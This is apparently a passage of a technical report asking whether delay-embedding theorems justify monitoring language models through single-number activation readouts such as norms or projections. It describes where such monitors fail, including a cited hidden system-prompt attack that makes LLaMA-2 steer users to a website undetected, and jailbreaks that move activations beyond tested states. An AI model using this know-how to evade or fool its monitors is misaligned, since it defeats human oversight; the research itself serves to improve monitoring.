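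A monitor's designer rarely chooses a readout at random. *A First Analysis of the Stability of Takens' Embedding* (Yap, Eftekhari and colleagues, 2014) studies a system that shows why this matters. The system's state is a long list of zeros with a single 1, which moves one place at each step and returns to the start after the last place. If the readout is a weighted sum with weights chosen at random from +1 and −1, a long enough run of readings reveals where the 1 is.

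Two simpler readouts of this system, the sum of the entries and the length of the vector, always equal 1, so no number of readings could replace the missing dimensions. Both fail because they share a regularity with the system, and the most natural formulas tend to have such regularities.

Genericity is also no basis for ranking the readouts that work. We saw that x₃ in the Lorenz system cannot distinguish a state from its mirror image on the other wing. Reading x₃ + 0.001x₁ instead does distinguish them, since x₁ has opposite signs on the two wings, but the difference can be very small. The system's two resting points are mirror images 24 units apart, yet the new readout is 27.008 at one and 26.992 at the other. With a typical error of 0.1 in each reading, a monitor would have to average several hundred readings to tell the two points apart reliably.

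### When distances survive

A stronger property than a one-to-one correspondence is a stable embedding, in which the delay vectors also roughly preserve the distances between states. Eftekhari, Yap and colleagues (2016), in *Stabilizing Embedology*, require that for every pair of states x and y on the attractor,

lower bound ≤ ‖Φ(x) − Φ(y)‖² / (d ‖x − y‖²) ≤ upper bound

with both bounds positive and, ideally, close together. For the two Lorenz resting points, the ratio is 0.5 if the monitor reads x₁ and 0.0000005 if it reads x₃ + 0.001x₁. A small ratio means that a little noise in the readings corresponds to a large error in the state.

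Their guarantee covers readouts built as random weighted sums of a fixed family of functions. The family as a whole has to preserve distances reasonably well, and the system's rule must not stretch or compress them without limit. The main condition concerns how differently two paths look from one moment to the next. For any two states, write down the difference between their paths at each of the d moments, as measured by every function in the family, and make each moment a row of a matrix. The stable rank of this matrix is

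R = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

where σ₁, σ₂ and so on are its singular values, which measure how much the rows vary in each independent direction, largest first. With three equal singular values, R is 3. With values of 1, 0.1 and 0.1, the ordinary rank is still 3 but R is only 1.02, because nearly all the difference lies in one direction.

Stability requires the smallest R over all pairs of states to exceed a multiple of the attractor's dimension. This multiple grows logarithmically with the attractor's volume and with how tightly the attractor bends or folds back near itself. Eftekhari and colleagues leave a constant in this condition unspecified, so the condition does not directly give the number of readings needed.

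It does explain why more readings can stop helping. If the monitor samples too often, successive rows are nearly identical and R stays close to 1. If it samples a chaotic system too rarely, the difference between two paths changes so much in size between readings that a few rows dominate. In both cases R levels off as d increases. Yap and Rozell (2010), in *Stable Takens’ Embeddings for Linear Dynamical Systems*, had already found such plateaus for linear systems with fixed linear readouts.

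The moving 1 is a favourable case, because each step adds a fresh random weight to the readings. Two delay vectors of 20 readings differ in about 10 places, and that number typically deviates by about 22%. With 80 readings, they differ in about 40 places, and the deviation is about 11%. Quadrupling the readings therefore halves the distortion, in line with the rate Yap and colleagues derive.

For linear readouts, R cannot exceed the number of state variables, or the dimension of any smaller flat subspace that contains the attractor. Yap and colleagues therefore say that their first result is inadequate for the Lorenz system, which has only three variables. The later theorem removes this limit by allowing nonlinear functions in the family.

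By both theorems, most readouts in a family are good, but a direction computed from labelled data isn't a random member of any family. It could preserve the target far better than a random direction, or it could lie in one of the rare bad sets. Eftekhari and colleagues suggest a check that uses only the readings. It consists of estimating the volume and dimension of the set of delay vectors for various sampling intervals and numbers of readings, dividing the volume by d raised to half the dimension, and looking for a range where the result stays nearly constant.

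### When something outside drives the system

Takens' theorem excludes outside influences, but most systems of practical interest have them. Stark treats a system with state x and an input with its own state y:

next x = f(x, y)

next y = g(y)

Applying the original theorem with (x, y) as the state does not guarantee that a readout of x alone will work. The theorem covers typical readouts, and a typical readout of the enlarged system depends on both x and y. A sensor on a driven pendulum measures only the pendulum, so we cannot repair a failing readout by mixing in a little of y, as the theorem would allow.

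Stark proved a separate theorem for readouts of x alone. If the system's state x has m dimensions and the input's state y has n, then 2(m + n) + 1 readings typically recover both, so a monitor can reconstruct an unseen input from its effect on the system. If the monitor already knows y, 2m + 1 readings typically suffice to recover x, apart from exceptional values of y. With m = 2 and n = 5, knowing y reduces the number of readings needed from 15 to 5.

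The first of these results requires the input's short cycles to be isolated, and a natural sampling scheme breaks this condition. Suppose a daily cycle drives the system and the monitor takes one reading per day. The phase of the cycle is then the same at every reading, and for each phase the system may have a state it returns to daily. These states form a curve as the phase varies. A readout with a peak along the curve gives equal values on either side of the peak, so two different phases produce the same constant readings. Small changes to the readout don't fix this. The monitor can still reconstruct the system at one fixed time of day, which is often enough.

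### When chance drives the system

Stark's 1999 theorems require the input to come from a finite-dimensional deterministic system, which rules out random inputs such as coin tosses. *Delay Embeddings for Forced Systems. II. Stochastic Forcing* (Stark, Broomhead, Davies and colleagues, 2003) extends them to arbitrary and random inputs. For typical f and h and almost every input sequence, 2m + 1 readings determine the state.

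However, the correspondence between delay vectors and states depends on the input sequence, so using it requires knowing which inputs occurred. Richter and Schreiber illustrate this in *Phase space embedding of electrocardiograms* with a point that turns by a fixed angle at each step while its distance from the centre changes at random. Suppose the angle is 90° and the monitor records horizontal positions of 0.71 and then −0.71. The point may have started at 45° and stayed at distance 1, or started at 30° and moved from distance 0.82 to 1.41. Each further reading adds another unknown distance. Given the distances, the two readings determine the starting angle.

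Sometimes the input can be inferred from the readings alone. Richter and Schreiber simulated a damped oscillator that received kicks of random strength at random times. When the kicks were at least one full period apart, the oscillator had time to settle, and its delay vectors preserved the two-dimensional structure of the true states without any record of the kicks. When the gaps ranged from zero to half a period, the delay vectors showed no clear structure.

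The theory offers much less when the inputs are not recorded. *Measure-Theoretic Time-Delay Embedding* (Botvinick-Greenhouse, Oprea and colleagues, 2024) notes that the theorems require more readings as the dimension of the space of random influences rises, and that they no longer hold for general random systems in which that space is infinite-dimensional. The paper's own theorem concerns probability distributions over states instead of single states, but it still relies on an ordinary delay embedding. *From the Stochastic Embedding Sufficiency Theorem to a Superspace Diffusion Framework* (2026) adds that Stark and colleagues proved that embeddings exist but did not give a method for computing them from data.

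Noise inside a system is often modeled as an independent random displacement of the state at every step. Muldoon, Broomhead and colleagues (1998), in *Delay embedding in the presence of dynamical noise*, proved an embedding theorem that covers this kind of noise, but it requires several signals recorded at once, so it doesn't apply to a monitor that records only one.

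## Do language models meet the conditions of these theorems?

Takens' theorem covers systems that follow the same deterministic, invertible rule at every step, with no outside influence. From token to token, a language model follows the same rule, but chance and users' messages affect each step. From layer to layer, nothing is random, but the rule changes at every step.

### The state across tokens

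When a model computes its next token, attention uses the key-value cache, which stores vectors from every earlier position. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics…* (Pakniyat, 2026) proves that this cache is an exact internal state, meaning that the cache and the newest token together give the same result as processing the whole text again. This works because a token's vectors depend only on that token and the ones before it, so later text never changes them.

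GPT-2-small has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers. Each new token adds two vectors of that size to the cache at every layer, or 18,432 numbers in all, so the cache holds nearly 19 million numbers at the model's limit of 1,024 tokens. *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (Oren, Hassid and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes a transformer as a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, with no limit on the memory's size. Takens' theorem assumes a state with a fixed number of dimensions, m, and requires 2m + 1 readings. If the state grows by 18,432 numbers per token and the monitor takes one reading per token, the number of readings never reaches 2m + 1.

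The text is a much shorter description of the same state, because the model computes the whole cache from it. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) proves that the last K tokens form a Markov chain, where K is the length of the context window. Once we know those tokens, earlier ones don't affect the probabilities of what comes next.

The step from one window to the next is invertible only until the window fills up. After that, the model drops the oldest token at every step, so two windows that differ only in that token can lead to the same next window. This violates a condition of Takens' theorem, but it matters little for monitoring because the dropped token no longer affects what the model does.

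### Chance and outside influences

Models usually draw the next token at random from the probabilities they compute. Setting the "temperature" to zero makes the model always choose the most probable token, but a commercial service's output can still vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this variation to rounding. A computer rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. In one demonstration, adding the same eight numbers in different orders gave 102 different sums. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may then differ.

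Perfect determinism would bring another problem, because a model with a finite context window that always picks the most probable token must eventually repeat itself, as Pakniyat shows. The number of possible windows is finite, so one eventually recurs, and the same text follows it forever. These loops are the model's only attractors, and an ordinary 500-token response normally ends before the model reaches one.

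User messages and tool results are external inputs. In Pakniyat's description, a tool call stops generation, an external program runs, and its result enters the context in a single jump. Stark's theorems for driven systems allow random inputs if someone records them, and the operator's transcript contains every input.

The transcript and the model's weights determine every hidden state, apart from rounding, so there is no missing state for a delay vector to reconstruct. But the operator still lacks a formula for determining whether the refusal is fading in a given state. The useful question is therefore whether the readings determine the target, which is the question behind functional observability.

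### What the output reveals

In *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024) formally analyze whether language models are observable, that is, whether an outsider who reads only the output can work out what the model is doing. They define the "state" as the window of recent tokens and call the activations the "mental state".

For a model that chooses its tokens deterministically, they prove that an outsider can recover the last t tokens of the window after the model has generated t tokens, and the whole window once the generated text fills it. The proof takes only a few lines because each generated token goes into the window. An outsider who can also read the prompt knows the state from the start. Models without hidden prompts are therefore generally observable from their output.

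Adding a system prompt (operator instructions that the user may not be able to read) changes the result. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B 100 different one-token system prompts and compared up to 100 tokens of output. The largest group of system prompts with identical output contained 35% of the prompts for GPT-2 and 20% for LLaMA-2-7B. They then optimised a user prompt for GPT-2 to tell the system prompts apart, which cut the largest group to 1% but did not make the model observable.

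Liu and colleagues also built a system prompt out of artificial vectors to show how this could hide an attack. When asked whether language models are dangerous, LLaMA-2-7B gave the same first sentence with or without this prompt, but with the prompt it then directed the user to a website. A monitor that read only the text could not have told the two cases apart during that first sentence. One that read activations might have, though they did not test this.

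The positive result does not extend to the readouts in this report. Each generated token is one choice out of tens of thousands and becomes part of the state, so recording the tokens reveals the window piece by piece. Recording a norm or a projection does not do this, because neither enters the state. The result also requires the model to pass information forward as tokens. Liu and colleagues prove that a model can be unobservable, even without a hidden prompt, if it feeds vectors back into itself.

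### The state across layers

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) treat the layers of Llama 3.1 8B as time steps. They record the residual stream at the last token twice per layer, before attention and before the MLP, which gives 64 vectors of 4,096 numbers. The vectors change faster in later layers, and the rate of change rises most steeply in the last third of the model. This is one sign that the model does not apply the same rule at every layer.

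A monitor that records one weighted sum at each of the 64 points gets 64 readings. Even if every layer were linear, these readings could determine at most 64 independent combinations of the 4,096 numbers that entered the first layer. Attention also brings in vectors from other tokens, which act as outside inputs to the token the monitor follows.

The 64 readings probably carry less information than 64 independent ones would. Fernando and Guitchounts compared each entry of the vector with the same entry at the next point and found correlations above 0.8 even in the earliest layers and higher ones in later layers. Later readings would then mostly repeat earlier ones, as happens when a monitor samples a slow system too often.

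They also report attractor-like behaviour in the lower layers, where paths tend to correct themselves after a disturbance. This may make the model more reliable, but it can also make monitoring harder. If the layers pull different states together, the differences between those states become smaller and harder to detect in later readings.

### Different prompts give different vectors

Parts of a transformer discard information, so we might expect many prompts to end up with the same hidden state. For example, Pakniyat shows that layer normalisation, which rescales the hidden state before each attention and MLP step, gives the same result if we double the vector or add the same constant to all its entries.

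*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a model's initial weights are drawn from a continuous distribution, then with probability one any two different prompts give different hidden states at the last token. Training by gradient descent for any finite number of steps preserves this property.

The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' hidden states as a function of the model's weights. With the smooth activation functions that the theorem assumes, this function is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. A single choice of weights that separates the two prompts rules out the first case, and it is easy to construct, for instance by making an attention head attend to the first token where the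 prompts differ. The two hidden states therefore differ for almost all weights, and because there are finitely many prompts within the context limit, this holds for every pair at once. It still holds after training because a gradient step cannot map a set of weights with positive volume to a set with none.

Experiments by Nikolaou and colleagues are consistent with this. Among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, they found no two hidden states closer than their threshold of 0.000001. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. They also recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens exactly from GPT-2-small's activations. Their method used the hidden states at every position, and they left an efficient method that needs only the last hidden state to future work.

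In exact arithmetic, the last hidden state identifies the prompt and so determines everything the model computes next. But the model can't continue from that state alone and still needs the cache. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) adds that models are invertible only if we restrict the inputs to text. If the inputs can be arbitrary vectors, many of them can give the same output.

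Rounding also limits the result. GPT-2-small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ possible prompts of 1,024 tokens. A hidden state of 768 numbers with 16 bits each can take at most about 10³⁶⁹⁹ values. Some prompts must therefore share a hidden state at that precision, but people would probably never write those prompts.

### Almost every direction separates the data

Injectivity applies to the whole activation vector, but a monitor reduces that vector to one number. A short derivation shows that, for a finite set of distinct vectors, nearly any weighted sum of a vector's entries still gives a different reading for each one.

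Two different hidden states x and y have the same projection on a direction r only if

r · (x − y) = 0

A direction r gives two different states the same readout only when r is at a right angle to the difference between them. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, these directions form a flat slice of 4,095 dimensions, which has no volume. Each pair of states rules out one such slice. A finite number of these slices together still has no volume, so a direction chosen at random separates every pair with probability one.

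Under the condition of Sauer, Yorke and Casdagli, which *Position* (2026) restates, one reading is also enough to separate the points of a finite set, because such a set has dimension zero. A refusal direction and a direction made of random numbers both do this, so separability alone cannot rank readouts.

It is also useless at realistic precision. If the readings of 50,000 hidden states are spread at random over a range, the closest two differ by about 1/50,000² of the range, or 0.4 billionths. A 16-bit number can take at most 65,536 values, so evenly spaced values are about 15 millionths of the range apart. About 19,000 of the 1.25 billion pairs of states would then have exactly the same stored reading.

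Those 19,000 coincidences do harm only if the target differs between states that share a reading. Suppose two readouts both separate all 50,000 states in exact arithmetic. After rounding, one gives equal readings only to states in which the model is refusing equally firmly, while the other gives equal readings to some refusing and complying states. Only the first is useful to a monitor. To compare readouts, we need to know how much the target varies among states with nearly the same reading.

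### A Takens-type theorem for language models

Takens' original theorem also requires the states to form a smooth manifold. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tested this for the vectors that models assign to tokens before the first layer. They counted how many other tokens lie within a given distance of each token. On a smooth surface of dimension D, this count should grow roughly as the distance raised to the power D. They found abrupt changes in this growth around some tokens in all four models they tested, and so rejected the assumption of a smooth manifold with limited curvature. This result alone doesn't rule out applying the theorems to language models, because the test covers only the input vectors and the later theorem of Sauer, Yorke and Casdagli does not need a manifold.

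Robinson, Dey and Kushner (2025), in *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts*, prove a version of Takens' theorem for models that generate one token at a time. They keep the start of a prompt fixed, vary the last token and take ℓ measurements at each of m response tokens. If the possible last tokens lie in a smooth space of dimension d, the measurements typically identify the last token when

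2d < m × ℓ

provided that m is no larger than the context window and ℓ no larger than the dimension of the model's vectors. For Llemma-7B, a model for mathematics, they take d to be at most 28. Recording the three highest probabilities at 30 response tokens gives 90 measurements, more than the 56 that the formula requires them to exceed. A monitor with one reading per token would need 57 response tokens.

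This result is the closest thing to a guarantee for language models, but it covers much less than a monitor would need. It recovers one token after a known prefix. The experiment also repeated each prompt many times to estimate the probabilities, whereas a monitor gets one run of each conversation.

Recovering a whole context is harder. For a context of w tokens, Robinson, Dey and Chiang's conditions require more than 2wd/ℓ response tokens but no more than w, where ℓ is the dimension of the model's vectors. If we set ℓ = 1 for a monitor that keeps one number per token, these two requirements contradict each other whenever d is at least 1. The conditions are only sufficient, so recovery may still be possible, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

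The later theorem also assumes that someone chooses the measurement first and the model is then typical for that choice. In practice the model comes first. Robinson, Dey and Kushner acknowledge this mismatch and note that a bad measurement can be useless no matter what the model is. They expect engineers to avoid such measurements, which seems optimistic because several natural formulas have symmetries that hide the target.

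### How many dimensions does a response have?

Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2025), in *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models*, offer a measurement that seems to answer this. At each position in a text they record the logarithm of the probability of every possible next token. They then calculate S(ε), the share of all pairs of positions whose vectors are less than ε apart. If

S(ε) ∝ εᴰ

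for small ε, then D is the correlation dimension. For articles from the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, well-trained models gave values near 6.5.

Doubling 6.5 does not show that 14 readings are enough. Du and Tanaka-Ishii say that delay embedding is sensitive to noise and to the number of readings, and that it rarely works well except in simple systems with few dimensions. Language models are random and have very many dimensions, so noise often dominates the delay vectors and makes the estimated dimension too high.

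They checked consistency by stacking three and then five successive vectors. S(ε) grew at about the same rate as with single vectors at small distances, but faster at large distances, which they attribute to accumulated noise. They conclude that one vector of next-token probabilities is enough to estimate the dimension. But each vector has tens of thousands of entries, so we can't infer from this check whether a history of single numbers would work.

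The dimension also depends on the text. For Qwen2.5-32B, it ranged from 3.3 to 8.3 across the encyclopedia articles, while simple repeated patterns averaged 1.8 with the models used for that test. A model that starts repeating itself has moved to a set of much lower dimension, so the number of readings that suits one kind of response may be wrong for another. Correlation dimension can be lower than the box-counting dimension that the theorem uses, so doubling it could give too few readings even in a deterministic system.

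### Sequence models can learn to use a history

There is better evidence that a transformer can extract hidden variables from a series of single numbers. *Delay Embedding Theory of Neural Sequence Models* (Ostrow, Eisen and Fiete, 2024) trained small models to predict the next value of one variable of the Lorenz system from its noisy past values. The models were one-layer transformers and state-space models, which compress the past into a memory of fixed size. The paper then trained decoders to recover the two variables the models had never received.

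The state-space models and the transformers both learned usable delay embeddings. The state-space models represented the hidden variables better from the start, and the transformers approached the same quality during training. Models tended to predict better when the hidden variables could be decoded more accurately from their activations, with a correlation of 0.76 when the decoder was nonlinear.

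These models reconstructed an outside system with three variables, while a safety monitor would have to infer something about the language model itself. The experiment still suggests a practical approach, training a small network to estimate the target from recent readings, but this would have to be tested on refusal.

### Targets that are easy to read out

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) studies transformers trained on sequences from simple random processes with hidden states. Theory predicts that these models should keep track of a belief state, which is a list of probabilities for the process's current hidden state, because updating this list after every token is the best way to predict the sequence.

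One of their examples is a process that produces 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats. An observer who joins at an unknown point and sees 0 then 1 can infer that the next digit is the random one and the digit after it is 0. If the observer sees 1 then 0 instead, the next digit is also equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the one after it is 0 only a quarter of the time. The observer's two belief states therefore give the same prediction for the next token but not for the token after that. A readout based only on next-token scores would have the same value for both states, at least until the next reading.

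In an experiment with a process that had three hidden states, Shai and colleagues used linear regression to find the belief state in the final layer. It lay in a two-dimensional plane of the 64-dimensional residual stream, where the points formed the fractal that the theory predicts. The belief state consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it has two free numbers and a single one-dimensional projection cannot recover all of it. Such a projection can recover the probability of one hidden state, which is enough if that is the target.

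A second process produced two random digits and then a third that depended on whether the first two were equal. This time all the layers together contained a good linear representation of the belief state, but no single layer did. A monitor that read only one layer could therefore have missed this information.

The processes Shai and colleagues studied had only three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. They expect belief states for natural language to have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a model would have to compress them. They leave open which distinctions would survive compression, and a safety monitor depends on the survival of the distinctions it is meant to detect.

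### What carries over

Some developers already apply Takens' argument to monitors, although these gaps remain. Project Navi's *Takens' Embedding & Attractor Reconstruction* describes a monitor that compares two ways of computing attention and records the difference as one number per attention head and token. It states "We are reconstructing an attractor", but its status line calls the idea "theoretically motivated" and lists validation as planned. In a pilot, 338 of 1,024 heads showed clearly different patterns for correct and incorrect answers. Project Navi accepts that this does not prove the theory. The monitor uses three successive readings, and the embedding theorem guarantees that three are enough only for a set of dimension below 1.5. The pilot's result could still be useful, because a pattern can distinguish correct from incorrect answers without reconstructing an attractor.

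The questions behind the theorems still apply to language models, and engineers can investigate them directly. To see what a readout merges, they can collect hidden states with nearly equal readings and measure how much the target varies among them. To see whether history helps, they can add earlier readings one at a time and check whether estimates of the target improve on new conversations. Running the same prompt repeatedly would show how much of the change in a reading comes from chance.

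The rank test can also work when the rule changes from layer to layer. Software can calculate how a small change to the hidden state affects each later reading, which gives the rows for the functional observability test. If the target has a formula, such as the probability that the next token is a refusal word, the test shows whether noise-free readings would determine small changes in the target near that state.

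Each of these checks covers only the states and conversations tested. A readout could pass all of them on ordinary refusals and still fail on a new jailbreak that moves the model's activations into untested states, and no embedding theorem rules that out.

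## What does the activation norm detect?

The norm is the same for all states of the same length, whatever their direction. The rules in the refusal example are symmetric, so a refusing model that starts at (1, 0) and a complying model that starts at (−1, 0) give the same series of readings: 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on.

Real models are unlikely to have this exact symmetry, but most changes to a hidden state still barely affect its norm. Suppose a hidden state consists of a refusal component of length 10 and, at a right angle to it, a remainder of length 100. The norm is √(100² + 10²), or about 100.5. If the refusal component disappears, the norm falls to 100, a change of 0.5%. If the component then reappears at length 10 in the opposite direction, so that the model leans as strongly towards compliance as it did towards refusal, the norm returns to about 100.5.

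In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Guda reports that hidden states in the models tested vary little in norm and differ mostly in direction. Guda also cites an experiment by Vardhan and Sai Teja in which changing the direction of hidden states damaged language modelling far more than changing their norm by a matched amount.

### Each block discards the norm

The attention and MLP blocks of most current models read a rescaled copy of the hidden state. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write the rescaling as

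RMSNorm(h) = √d × h / ‖h‖

where d is the number of entries. The result always has length √d, which is 64 for a vector of 4,096 numbers. The norm is therefore the one property of the hidden state that the next block can't use. The same holds for the output layer, so the norm at the last layer has no effect on the next token.

The norm still matters indirectly, because each block adds its output to the original vector, not the rescaled copy. If a block adds a vector of length 10 at a right angle to a hidden state of length 20, the state turns by 27°. The same vector turns a state of length 100 by only 6°. A long hidden state is therefore harder for later layers to turn.

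### A few entries can dominate the norm

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen et al., 2024) found that a handful of entries in a model's activations are thousands of times larger than the rest. An entry counts as massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median size. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest entry was 2,622 and the median was 0.2.

Suppose a vector has one entry of 2,622 and 4,095 entries of 0.5. Its norm is 2,622.2, and doubling all the small entries raises it only to 2,622.8. Across 100 text samples, the largest entry had a standard deviation of 141, so its ordinary variation would change the norm far more than doubling every other entry would.

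In LLaMA2-7B, the massive entries occur at two fixed places in the vector, and only for the first token and the first full stop or line break. In Mixtral-8x7B, they also occur for words such as "and" and "of". Sun and colleagues found that setting four of these entries to zero in LLaMA2-7B lowered average accuracy on five tests from 68.95% to 36.75%, but setting them to their average values left it at 68.94%. The model needs these entries, but their exact values contain almost no information about the text.

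Sun and colleagues (2026) found that one or two early blocks add the huge values and that late blocks cancel them by adding their opposites. In all seven models tested, more than 98% of the vocabulary triggered these values when placed first in the text. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* that a single entry in the input to one MLP block controls whether they appear. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that once they appear, the token's norm stays stable through the middle layers. A monitor that follows the first token's norm from layer to layer would therefore record a jump, a plateau and a drop for almost any prompt.

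The size of the massive entries also depends on details of training that hardly affect how well the model predicts text. Among the 7-billion-parameter models trained for the 2026 paper, the standard design had a largest activation of 3,818 and a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 10.1. With an extra rescaling step after each block, the figures were 520 and 9.8. A norm threshold that works for one model may therefore be useless for another.

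A monitor's designer can reduce the problem by skipping the affected tokens or leaving the affected entries out of the sum. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) lists three such entries each for GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models.

### A comparison with a trained readout

*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) compares how well the norm and a trained linear probe predict the model's loss on each token, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. The model's output already predicts much of this loss. For example, the loss is usually low when the top candidate has a probability of 95%. Carmichael asks whether activations contain further information about the loss, and calls a model "observable" if a linear probe can read that information. This differs from Kalman's observability.

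The experiment uses Wikipedia text and has four steps:

1. Fit a linear formula that predicts each token's loss from the top candidate's probability and the norm.
2. Label each token by whether its actual loss was above or below the prediction.
3. Train a linear probe to predict these labels from the hidden states at one layer, leaving the model unchanged.
4. On new text, rank the tokens by probe score and by loss. Remove from both rankings whatever the top probability and the norm predict, then correlate what remains.

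The result is a partial correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. On the smallest GPT-2, it was +0.282 for the probe and −0.002 for the norm.

The norm had to score about zero here because step 4 removes everything the norm predicts. When the norm is also the readout under test, nothing is left to correlate. The sum of squared entries, another readout in the comparison, is the square of the norm and ranks tokens identically, so it also scored about zero (−0.010).

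Carmichael's correlations between the probe's score and the loss after removing the effect of each control are more informative.

| Control | GPT-2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.514 | 0.650 | 0.175 |
| Norm only | 0.514 | 0.646 | 0.212 |
| Top probability only | 0.289 | 0.236 | 0.092 |
| Both | 0.289 | 0.240 | 0.107 |

Controlling for the norm alone never lowers the correlation by more than 0.004, so the norm explains almost none of the probe's success. This result does not show how well the norm would predict loss by itself.

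The top probability explains far more. Across 14 models from six families, controlling for it and the norm removed an average of 60.3% of the probe's raw correlation, ranging from 43.8% for GPT-2 to 75.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On this target, a seemingly impressive probe mostly measures the model's confidence, which anyone with access to the output probabilities could measure directly.

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, found something similar for wrong answers. Adding hidden states to a strong detector that combined the information available from the output raised AUROC by about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice questions.

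Part of the remaining signal in Carmichael's study also comes from the output. Controlling for how evenly the model spreads its probability over all tokens reduces GPT-2's partial correlation from 0.289 to 0.211. In a stricter test, Carmichael trained a small network to predict loss from the final layer's activations and controlled for its predictions too. This left a partial correlation of 0.140, about half of the 0.289. The probe's readout from an earlier layer therefore contains information that this network's predictions do not.

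### A signal that can disappear during training

In some models, little of this signal is left at the end of training. The Pythia models are useful for testing this because their developers trained every size on the same collection of text with nearly the same method. The three Pythia models with 24 layers and 16 attention heads had partial correlations of 0.100, 0.105 and 0.106, while the other six ranged from 0.208 to 0.382. Carmichael considers the signal lost at 0.15 or below, because random and badly trained probes score in or near that range. Nonlinear probes and probes on other layers did not recover the signal.

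Checkpoints show that the signal was present early in training. The table compares a 1-billion-parameter model (16 layers, 8 heads) with a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the affected group.

| Training step | Pythia 1B | Pythia 1.4B |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.315 | 0.297 |
| 1,000 | 0.303 | 0.314 |
| 16,000 | 0.134 | 0.123 |
| 32,000 | 0.252 | 0.113 |
| 64,000 | 0.257 | 0.214 |
| 128,000 | 0.206 | 0.125 |
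| 143,000 (end) | 0.246 | 0.106 |

The larger model had the better final perplexity, 18.4 against 20.6, so a probe can get worse at finding a model's mistakes even as the model gets better at predicting text. With the stricter control, the final value was 0.003 for the larger model and 0.120 for the smaller one.

However, the values vary a lot during training. The larger model scored higher at step 64,000 than the smaller one did at step 128,000, so a developer who tested a single checkpoint could have reached the wrong conclusion. All three affected models ended with similar values, which is somewhat reassuring.

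The paper's title overstates the role of architecture. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same layer count, head count and width, yet they scored 0.313 and 0.093. Carmichael accepts that the training method changes which designs lose the signal. Within Pythia, any size with 24 layers also has 16 heads, and vice versa, so the data can't separate the effects of layer count and head count.

The practical gain is small even where the signal survives. Carmichael counted a token as an error if its loss was above the median, and let the probe and the confidence monitor each flag 10% of tokens. On GPT-2, the errors that the probe caught and the confidence monitor missed made up 10.8% of all errors. A random ranking in place of the probe would have given 8.1%.

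None of this tests for harmful intent. A model can write dangerous instructions in fluent, predictable text with low loss on every token. Carmichael suggests whether refusals are appropriate as a possible future target for the same method. Until someone runs that test, the Pythia result is a reason to check each new model separately, since a readout that works on one model may detect nothing in another.

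### Where the norm does carry a signal

The strongest evidence for the norm comes from research on reasoning. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared activation norms in Qwen3 models answering questions with and without written reasoning. Norms were consistently higher with reasoning, and the gap was larger in later layers.

They also used sparse autoencoders, networks that split a hidden state into many separate features, to find features that are more active during reasoning. In four models, the rank correlation between the norm and these features was 0.84 to 0.88. This figure covers all layers, and both quantities rise towards the end of the network, so depth alone probably explains some of the agreement. In the last quarter of the layers, the norm also correlated with the model's uncertainty about the next token, at 0.52 to 0.67.

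Zhang and colleagues explain the link by assuming that reasoning adds a component at roughly a right angle to the rest of the hidden state. Adding a component of length 30 to a state of length 100 would raise the norm to 104.4. By the same argument, a fading refusal would lower the norm, but so would the fading of any other component, and the norm alone wouldn't show which one had faded.

They then tested whether high-norm states matter by shrinking some hidden states to a tenth of their length in the last quarter of the layers. The table gives Qwen3-8B's accuracy when they did this to 1% of tokens.

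| Test | No change | Random tokens | High-norm tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 95.9% | 89.5% | 83.8% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 61.8% | 33.3% | 25.0% |
| Hard science questions (GPQA) | 54.7% | 41.8% | 11.8% |

High-norm states matter more than random ones. But they may include states with massive activations, which models need even for simple text, so the damage isn't necessarily specific to reasoning. The effect was also much smaller in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where GPQA accuracy fell from 50.5% to 47.6% when the intervention targeted high-norm tokens and to 48.6% when it targeted random ones.

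One of the paper's applications generates several answers and picks the one with the largest total norm, summed over tokens and layers. Longer answers tend to get larger totals, so any improvement from this method could partly reflect length. Zhang and colleagues warn that a norm that is high for school mathematics may be low for GPQA, which rules out a fixed threshold. They also say the norm measures the intensity of reasoning and not whether the answer is correct.

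For unusual inputs, they cite research on image classifiers, which tend to produce longer feature vectors for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. They expect language models to behave similarly because clearly separated word scores require longer vectors. But the rescaling before the output layer removes differences in length, so any such effect in these models would have to be indirect.

### Statistics of the norm over time

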